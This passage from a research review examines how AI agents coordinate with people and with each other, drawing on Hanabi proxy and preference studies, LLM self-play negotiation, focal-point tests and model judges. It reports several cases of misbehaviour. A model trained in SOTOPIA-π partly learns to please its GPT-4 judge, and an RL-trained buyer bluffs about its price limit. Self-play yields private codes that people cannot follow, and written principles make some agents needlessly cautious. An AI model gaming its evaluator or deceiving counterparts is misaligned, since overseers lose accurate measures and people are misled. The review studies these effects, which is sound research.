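The ranking matters only if the proxies respond as people would, so Dizdarević and colleagues compared them with human players. The two-player proxies predicted 63 per cent of moves in unseen human games, slightly fewer than the clones they came from. They gave hints on 45 and 48 per cent of the turns when a hint was available, compared with 47 per cent for people. When they played a card, they had about as much information about its colour and number as people did.

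These are averages, and two players can hint equally often but mean different things by their hints. Dizdarević and colleagues accept that only games with people can fully validate the proxies, and they leave those games to future work.

The proxies also learned from games that had gone well. Their two-player training set has an average score of 23.1 and a lowest score of 1, so it contains no games in which the players lost all their lives. The less selective sample that Fukushima and colleagues took from the same website averaged 18.5, and the BoardGameArena games averaged 15.9. A proxy that almost never loses all its lives is more dependable than most of the people it represents, so an agent could score higher with the proxy than it would with them.

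In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal tested which human conventions survive cloning. They trained a clone on 1,700 of the released games and measured its convention gap, which is the failure rate predicted from the literal content of the hints minus the actual failure rate of its plays, in percentage points. A negative gap means that plays failed more often than predicted.

| Play | People | Clone of people |
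|---|---|---|
| The newest card, right after a colour hint about it | 51 to 52 | 59.9 |
| A card played right after a colour hint about a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| A card played right after a number hint about a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| The newest card, when no hint has touched it | 48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone had learned the common convention that a colour hint marks a card as playable, but it had apparently lost indirect reference, including the finesse. It still sometimes played cards that no hint had touched, but not in the situations where people do. When such a card was the newest in its hand, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time.

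The choice of partner weakens this result. The clone scored zero in every game with its own copy, so Fukushima and Puphal tested it with a level 5 off-belief agent. That agent rarely uses indirect reference, so even a perfect copy of a human expert would act on signals that its partner had not sent. As a control, the researchers trained another clone on the same number of level 5 games, and it kept level 5's pattern of conventions well. But the control played with the agent it had copied, so it did not face the same mismatch. A test with human partners, or with the proxies, would show more clearly what the clone had lost.

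The deployed proxies may have kept more of the human conventions than the clone did. Indirect reference after a colour hint accounts for about 1 per cent of plays in the released games. A game that scores 23 points contains at least 23 plays, so the clone was trained on roughly 400 examples, while the full training set should contain about 25,000. In the control experiment, clones preserved more of their source's conventions as the number of training games grew from 1,858 to 20,000. Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the proxies themselves.

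The answer affects the comparison at the top of the table because off-belief agents rarely use indirect reference either. If the proxies also lack it, they will seldom expose this weakness, and off-belief learning's 21.0 points will overstate how well its agents play with the experts on hanab.live. The weakness may hardly matter with casual players, who have not learned the finesse. We can't test that with the proxies or the human games used to train them, because they all come from a community that teaches its conventions.

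### Which partners people prefer

Scores don't measure whether people like playing with an agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with the rule-based program SmartBot. The participants did not know which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it understood them better.

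Some people preferred SmartBot even though they did much worse with it. One participant scored a total of 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

The 19 more experienced participants rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that this knowledge becomes useless with a partner whose habits are unfamiliar. Other-Play removes signals that depend on particular colours, but it does not teach the agent the signals that experts expect.

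SmartBot contains no recorded human games either, but its author wrote common human conventions into its rules, so the preference for it may still show the value of human knowledge. The results of a 2019 experiment by Liang and colleagues are consistent with this. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41 per cent of its participants thought an agent that reasons about what hints imply was human, while 24 per cent thought so of an agent that chose hints without such reasoning.

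In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents, four games per agent. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so an agent can appeal to people without human data or hand-written conventions. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings, unlike in 2021. The clear preference found then may have depended on that study's many experienced players.

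Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner that scored well. Yet the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, excluding a program that moved at random. In a simple linear model, the score would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with a range of unfamiliar programs predicted ratings no better. Other-Play and Any-Play (an agent trained with deliberately varied behaviour) had the highest such averages, but people gave both low ratings.

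Obvious blunders seem to matter more. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. Of the card plays they flagged, 43 per cent were of cards the agent already had enough information to identify as unplayable. Ratings also fell steeply the more often an agent discarded a card it could have identified as playable. The researchers estimate that one more such mistake per hundred actions goes with a 9-point drop on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random program, no agent made this mistake more than about once in 200 actions, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. The agents also differed in many other ways that could have affected their ratings.

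A move that looks like a blunder may be a signal that the observer does not know. An expert might play a card that has received no clue because of a finesse, and a beginner would see a reckless gamble. An agent trained to avoid every such move could therefore please beginners but lose a convention that experts value.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents questionnaires for rating human and artificial partners on the same scale. In one study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program derived from human play, and an agent that had learned by playing with that program. The researchers expected ratings to fall in that order, and report that the questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. The students knew whether their partners were human when they rated them, which may have influenced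 the ratings.

None of these preference studies included an agent trained on human games. In 2025, Siu and colleagues left out piKL3 and a clone of human players because the developers had not released the models. A blind trial in which the same people played with both piKL3 and an off-belief agent would show whether training on human data makes people like an agent more as well as score higher with it.

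## Language-model agents: is human text enough of an anchor?

A large language model learns how people haggle, promise and hint from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it on a game. It therefore starts close to human usage, even without records of the game. This may not be enough, for two reasons. Self-play could move the model away from human usage, as it did with the Facebook bots, which also began by imitating English. And human text contains many conventions, so two partners who know them all may still pick different ones.

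### Self-play on Deal or No Deal

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein tested the first danger on a version of the game that Facebook's bots had played. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without showing it any human dialogues from the game. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model to imitate the dialogues of players who had scored above average. The method did not penalise departures from human language.

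They also varied the goal by setting each player's reward to X + cY, where X is what the player's items are worth to that player and Y is what the partner's items are worth to the partner. The game is the original mixed one when c = 0, fully cooperative when c = 1, and zero-sum when c = −1.

Mechanical Turk workers then played 1,175 games of the mixed and cooperative versions with models from different stages of training. The workers were paid more for higher scores, which gave them a reason to reach a deal. In the table, the scores after training are the highest reported, while the deal rates come from the tenth round. Cooperative scores are higher because they add up both players' points.

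| Goal | Training | Score with own copy | Score with people | Deals with own copy | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Before | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Mixed | After | 5.8 | 4.9 | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Before | 0.7 | 4.6 | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Cooperative | After | 12.1 | 11.6 | 91.0% | 64.0% |

Most of what the model learned in self-play therefore also worked with people, but it had mainly learned to finish the game. The untrained model invented items and made proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to, and training largely stopped this. In mixed games with people that ended in a deal, models from later rounds scored no higher than earlier ones (correlation −0.04). Liao and colleagues conclude that self-play did not teach negotiation tactics.

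The gap between self-play and play with people also showed signs of growing. In the cooperative game, the score with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round. By then, 90 per cent of games between copies ended in a Pareto-optimal division, compared with 38 per cent of games with people. The model's cooperative dialogues had grown much longer, and some people did not read its messages to the end. A copy always processes the whole message, so self-play did not train the model to be brief.

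Training on a few human games helped about as much as all that practice. After training on 300 dialogues from the 2017 data, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people in the mixed game, and two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7. When the researchers used dialogues written by GPT-4 instead, the model's score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 after two rounds, then fell to 3.6 in the third, although its score with a copy of itself barely changed. The model first trained on human dialogues still scored 5.5 with people after the third round. Liao and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the drop could be due to chance.

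They suggest several reasons the language held up better than in 2017. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to its own copy. A language model has also learned from the writing of many people, so playing with a copy may be more like practising with a varied population.

### The inverted proposals

After talking, each player privately lists the items it will take, and the deal counts only if the two lists add up to the whole pile. In the zero-sum version, the model learned instead to list what the other player should receive.

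Suppose the pile holds three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the first takes the books. If both players are copies of this model, each lists the other's share, so the first lists the hats and the ball and the second lists the books. The deal counts because the two lists cover every item exactly once. A person in the second seat would correctly list the hats and the ball, which the model has also listed, and the deal would fail. In a preliminary trial, about 95 per cent of games with people ended without an agreement.

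This is the backwards code from the "push red" example, but in a model trained on far more English than the Facebook bots. Its appearance in the zero-sum version is odd because the minimax theorem supports self-play in zero-sum games. The training filter is probably the reason. Few of these games earned positive scores, so the researchers also kept games that scored zero but ended in a valid agreement. That rewarded the copies for making their lists match, which is a coordination problem with two equally good solutions. Liao and colleagues attribute the code to the small number of successful games, which could let a strange habit that happened to work dominate the training data.

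### Choosing a convention with a sentence

Language can also help an agent and a person settle on a convention beforehand. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, built an anchor policy from a written instruction. They gave a language model the instruction and a description of the partner's last move, and used its answers to assign a probability to each possible action. The learner weighed these probabilities against expected reward with the same kind of rule that CICERO used to choose its moves. CICERO's anchor, however, came from human games.

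Their first test was a game with five balls, some worth +1 and the rest −1. Alice can see the values and calls out a number. Bob is blindfolded and either picks up a ball or quits. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table, now worth −1. A person would expect Bob to take the ball that Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning found other codes that scored just as well but looked arbitrary. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs produced the plan a person would expect. The instruction does not mention quitting, and the small language model could not determine when to quit, so the agents learned that part from the reward.

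Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions for playing Hanabi. One made colour hints mean "play this card", and the other made number hints mean the same. Starting from a level 1 off-belief agent, they trained agents to follow each instruction. Ten people then played three games each: one with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent without having seen its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

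| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

With only ten games per row, the first two scores are too close to rank. The third is clearly higher. Both instructed agents followed conventions that experienced players use, but this helped people only when they knew which convention the agent was following. A shared sentence is a prior agreement, so the result does not count as zero-shot coordination. In many practical settings, though, a person could read a short description of a machine's habits before working with it.

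Adding the language model's preferences to an agent after training worked much less well than letting the instruction influence training. It lowered the agent's score with its own copy and did little to improve its score with the instructed agents.

### What stands out to people and to models

Without prior agreement, people fall back on focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models find the same options salient, using 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player tries to match an unseen partner's answer. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score about 1.

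When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to human level or above.

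These scores measure agreement among models and agreement among people separately. Models could match the human score while agreeing on different answers, so a high score does not show that a model and a person would choose the same answer.

Another of their tests did combine the choices of models and people. Two players simultaneously divide a set of disks, and both lose points for any disk they assign differently. Aharon and colleagues paired two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss with the recorded choices of university students, who therefore could not react to either model. Both models averaged 28.5 points, but the students averaged 32.0 with the large model and only 18.8 with the small one. A developer who looked only at the model's own score would have missed this difference.

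Hayler and colleagues found a more direct sign of human-like reasoning. In their Hint-Guess test, one player shows a single card as a hint, and the other must use it to identify a target card. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the guesser has to work by elimination. Current language models scored as well as people had in an earlier study and used the same strategies, though they occasionally made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make.

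### Each model's "natural" code

The models did much worse when the wording suggested no particular answer. Hayler and colleagues tested them on the Cat and Dog game, in which using a free light as a private code can earn 10 points, while removing a wall guarantees 5. They told the models to expect independently developed partners and to aim for a high score with them.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that any code would be arbitrary, then chose "light on" to mean cat, partly to avoid paying for the wall. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed dog.

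The researchers also had five models write programs that could play both roles: Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 again, along with Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives scores averaged over the five models. Its last column shows the effect of giving them a short set of written principles.

| Who plays Alice and Bob | No shared principles | Shared principles |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
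| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

The first column shows the same pattern as self-play in the lever game, although these models had not been trained on the task. Programs written by different models scored less than Alice could have got by ending the game immediately. Many used alphabetical order, matching "cat" with the first signal, but they disagreed about whether "on" comes before "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language of the instructions, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

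Stronger models were not reliably better. The fairly small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often made up a convention and treated it as one its partner was sure to share. Claude Opus 5 improved with more effort, going from removing the wall in none of its trials at low effort to 74 per cent at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11 per cent of trials even at high effort, compared with about 75 per cent for the older GPT-5.2.

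Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy worsened coordination. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to identify the animal. The model apparently relied on its copy to understand the signal without giving the signal a consistent meaning.

In a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures had a similar cause. One player assumed that every hinted card should be played, a principle human players use, and the other did not. Both may have learned the principle from human text, but a player cannot infer from this whether its partner is following it.

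Hayler and colleagues present success in these toy games as necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world. The partners in Cat and Dog were other models, so the results do not show how people would do at the same task. A person might also invent a code for the light. The results most clearly show that human text does not make independently built models agree on a code.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

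The principles in the table are what Hayler and colleagues call a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text that all developers agree to give their agents. It tells the agent to avoid any action that depends on a signal or a division of roles that could just as well have been reversed, whereas the instructions in Hu and Sadigh's experiment name a convention. The definition serves roughly the same purpose as shuffling labels in Other-Play.

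In Cat and Dog, the text worked very well for models that chose each move directly. In a later test with four models, every pairing scored 5 in every game. Examples of good coordination from other games did not produce this result. The researchers also had a language model search for better wording, which produced a shorter text advising agents to prefer actions that "would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations".

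The hand-written text can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, where players can build a code as they go, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the text. With it, the model took the safe option every time and scored 50. In another game, where two players have to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, models following the text sometimes waited for each other, and Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. In a third game, programs by different models had nearly all found the same alphabetical code, and the text lowered their average score from 9.53 to 7.10.

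Neither version of the text improved scores in the small Hanabi game. A rule against arbitrary signals has limited use in a game where good players have strong reasons to use such signals.

### Conventions in populations of models

Language models can also develop conventions by interacting, without retraining. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five interactions but did not know it belonged to a group. For three of the four models tested, the groups agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

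People in similar experiments also reach a shared name solely by meeting in pairs. But the agents' winning letters were not random, and the favourites differed between models. This bias could appear even when single agents showed none. Given the letters Q and M, an agent based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first move, not significantly different from chance. But its later choices depended on the letter. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Differences like this add up over many meetings and push the group towards M.

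The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. In a laboratory experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn an established convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents present.

Ashery and colleagues think that conventions form and tip in qualitatively similar ways in groups of agents and groups of people, but that the collective bias may be specific to language models. They ran no human trials, so it is unclear whether people would favour the same letters. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the bias, so a company that deploys many copies of a model could see them adopt habits that did not appear in its tests of a single copy.

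### Bargaining for reward against a model

The 2017 recipe has returned with much stronger models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to haggle over real products. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and a program blocked any sale below the seller's cost. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price, a deal earns

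R = (B − P) / |B − C|

For example, with a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a buyer who agrees to a price of $35 earns 15/20 = 0.75. If there is no deal, the buyer earns zero. The researchers used no human dialogues and did not penalize unnatural language.

The buyer first learned to make very low offers, and the seller walked away. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again while keeping about 90 per cent of its deals. Liu and colleagues credit this last stage to persuasion. In one dialogue, the buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and closed at $30 after claiming it could go no higher.

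| Buyer | Reward with training seller | Deals | Reward with GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer | 0.77 | 92% | 0.41 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.18 | 91% |

The trained buyer still earned the most with a seller it had not trained with, so it had learned more than just one model's weaknesses. But its deal rate dropped 17 percentage points with the new seller, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. The Facebook bots also looked best with the partner they had trained with and lost deals with others.

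Liu and colleagues report no tests with human sellers. When the trained buyer reached a deal with its usual seller, it kept 84 per cent of the available gain and left the seller 16 per cent. In the ultimatum game, people typically reject shares below 20 per cent. Human sellers would not know the buyer's budget, so they could not tell how uneven the split was, but they might still be offended by an opening offer of $10 for an item listed at $70.

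Without such training, models differ from people in the other direction. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people and language models in the same trading game. The models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions based on fairness. Total gains could be similar despite these differences. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human buyers and sellers opened and settled near the middle of the range that both could accept. Their most common tactic was listening and asking questions, which they used 30 per cent of the time, but each model used it less than 5 per cent of the time. Several of the models were small and are now out of date.

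*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains agents by self-play on language games that include trading resources, and it also uses a model as a test opponent, one of Google's small Gemini models. Such a test can catch a code that only copies of the same agent share, like the inverted proposals, which also failed with GPT-4. It is much less likely to reveal a tactic that works on language models in general but annoys people.

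### When a model is also the judge

Prices and points come from the rules of a game, so an agent cannot raise them by flattering a judge. Social skill has no such score, so researchers often ask a language model to rate it. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) show what can happen when the model that rates social skill also guides training. They had GPT-4 invent social situations, such as persuading a friend to join a trip, and play both parts. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model, to imitate the conversations GPT-4 rated highly, and then its own highly rated conversations.

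They tested the result on 14 difficult situations, with GPT-3.5 as the partner. GPT-4 and human raters scored from 0 to 10 how well each agent achieved its goal.

| Agent | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

By GPT-4's ratings, the small model had almost caught up, but human raters still placed it about a point behind. The gap between the two kinds of rating grew as training went on, so the model was partly learning to produce what GPT-4 rates highly. People also rated the trained model higher than the original and found it more believable, but a developer who relied on GPT-4's ratings would have overestimated the gain. The human raters only read the conversations, so even their scores do not show how the agent would have done with a human partner.

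A model judge is safer when it checks facts and its verdicts don't influence training. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to flag messages that misstated an item's value, proposed something impossible or contradicted an agreement. Its verdicts matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 messages. They selected dialogues for training GPT-3.5 by game score alone, so training did not favor messages just because they looked consistent to GPT-4.
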